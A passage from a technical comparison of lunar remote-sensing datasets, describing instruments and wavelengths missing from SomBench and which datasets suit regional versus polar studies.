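SomBench lacks data from the Moon Mineralogy Mapper on India's Chandrayaan-1, which is a major omission. The instrument recorded 85 wavelengths up to 3,000 nanometres, while SomBench's mineral maps use wavelengths only up to about 2,600. Water and hydroxyl, a molecule of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, absorb light strongly between about 2,800 and 3,000 nanometres. Girona-Mata and colleagues credit Chandrayaan-1 with detecting signs of both in 2009. Moonstone includes eight of the instrument's wavelengths for 67% of the Moon's surface, and two of them are in the range where water and hydroxyl absorb strongly.

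Patil and colleagues say they chose missions that scientists routinely combine and that offer global coverage and complementary measurements. The mineral mapper's incomplete coverage can't be the only reason they left it out, because several SomBench layers cover only the poles.

Moonstone also has Lunar Prospector's gamma-ray maps of iron and titanium. These don't depend on sunlight, so they can be used to check composition maps made from reflected light. Both smaller datasets include Bouguer gravity, which is gravity with the estimated pull of the visible terrain subtracted. SomBench's lack of the Clementine map matters less, because its newer cameras cover similar wavelengths.

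SomBench uses data from four of the seven instruments on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, counting the orbiter's cameras as one. It leaves out the Lunar Exploration Neutron Detector, which maps hydrogen, and the Lyman Alpha Mapping Project, which observes dark craters using ultraviolet light from stars and hydrogen in space. Both are relevant to the search for ice. The third omitted instrument, a cosmic-ray telescope called CRaTER, mainly measures radiation and would add less to a surface map.

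For polar work, the most important photographs missing from SomBench are probably those from ShadowCam, a NASA camera on South Korea's Danuri orbiter. ShadowCam is far more sensitive than the Narrow Angle Cameras and photographs permanently shadowed ground at about 2 metres per pixel, using light scattered from nearby slopes. SomBench has heights, temperatures and radar data for such ground but no comparable images.

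SomBench, LunarChips and Moonstone all lack data from ShadowCam and China's Chang'e orbiters. Chang'e-2 photographed almost the whole Moon at 7 metres per pixel, which falls between the 1-metre and 100-metre scales of SomBench's two tracks. Kaguya's 10-metre Terrain Camera images could also help fill the gap between those scales, but SomBench uses them only through the elevation model.

### Choosing between a compact grid and a large corpus

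Moonstone and LunarChips are better starting points than SomBench for questions about regions, such as how rock types vary across the lava plains or which places resemble a known deposit. At 100 megabits per second, Moonstone's 72 GB of maps would take about an hour and a half to download, while all of SomBench would take 39 days. LunarFM's embeddings, which are suited to similarity searches, are even smaller and don't need a graphics processor.

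Neither LunarChips nor Prasad and Mazumder's dataset suits polar work well. LunarChips stops at 70 degrees latitude, and Prasad and Mazumder warn that most of their instruments have limited coverage beyond that. Both datasets are also too coarse for studying boulders, small craters or landing hazards, and neither shows the same ground under changing light. SomBench is the better choice for all of these uses, although its metre-scale tiles include little polar ground.

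A researcher can also combine SomBench and Moonstone by using the tile corners in SomBench's catalogue to cut the matching area from Moonstone's mineral mapper channels and add it as another layer. A coarse tile near the equator would be about 216 Moonstone pixels wide, enough to show how the minerals vary within it, while a fine tile would be only about two pixels wide.
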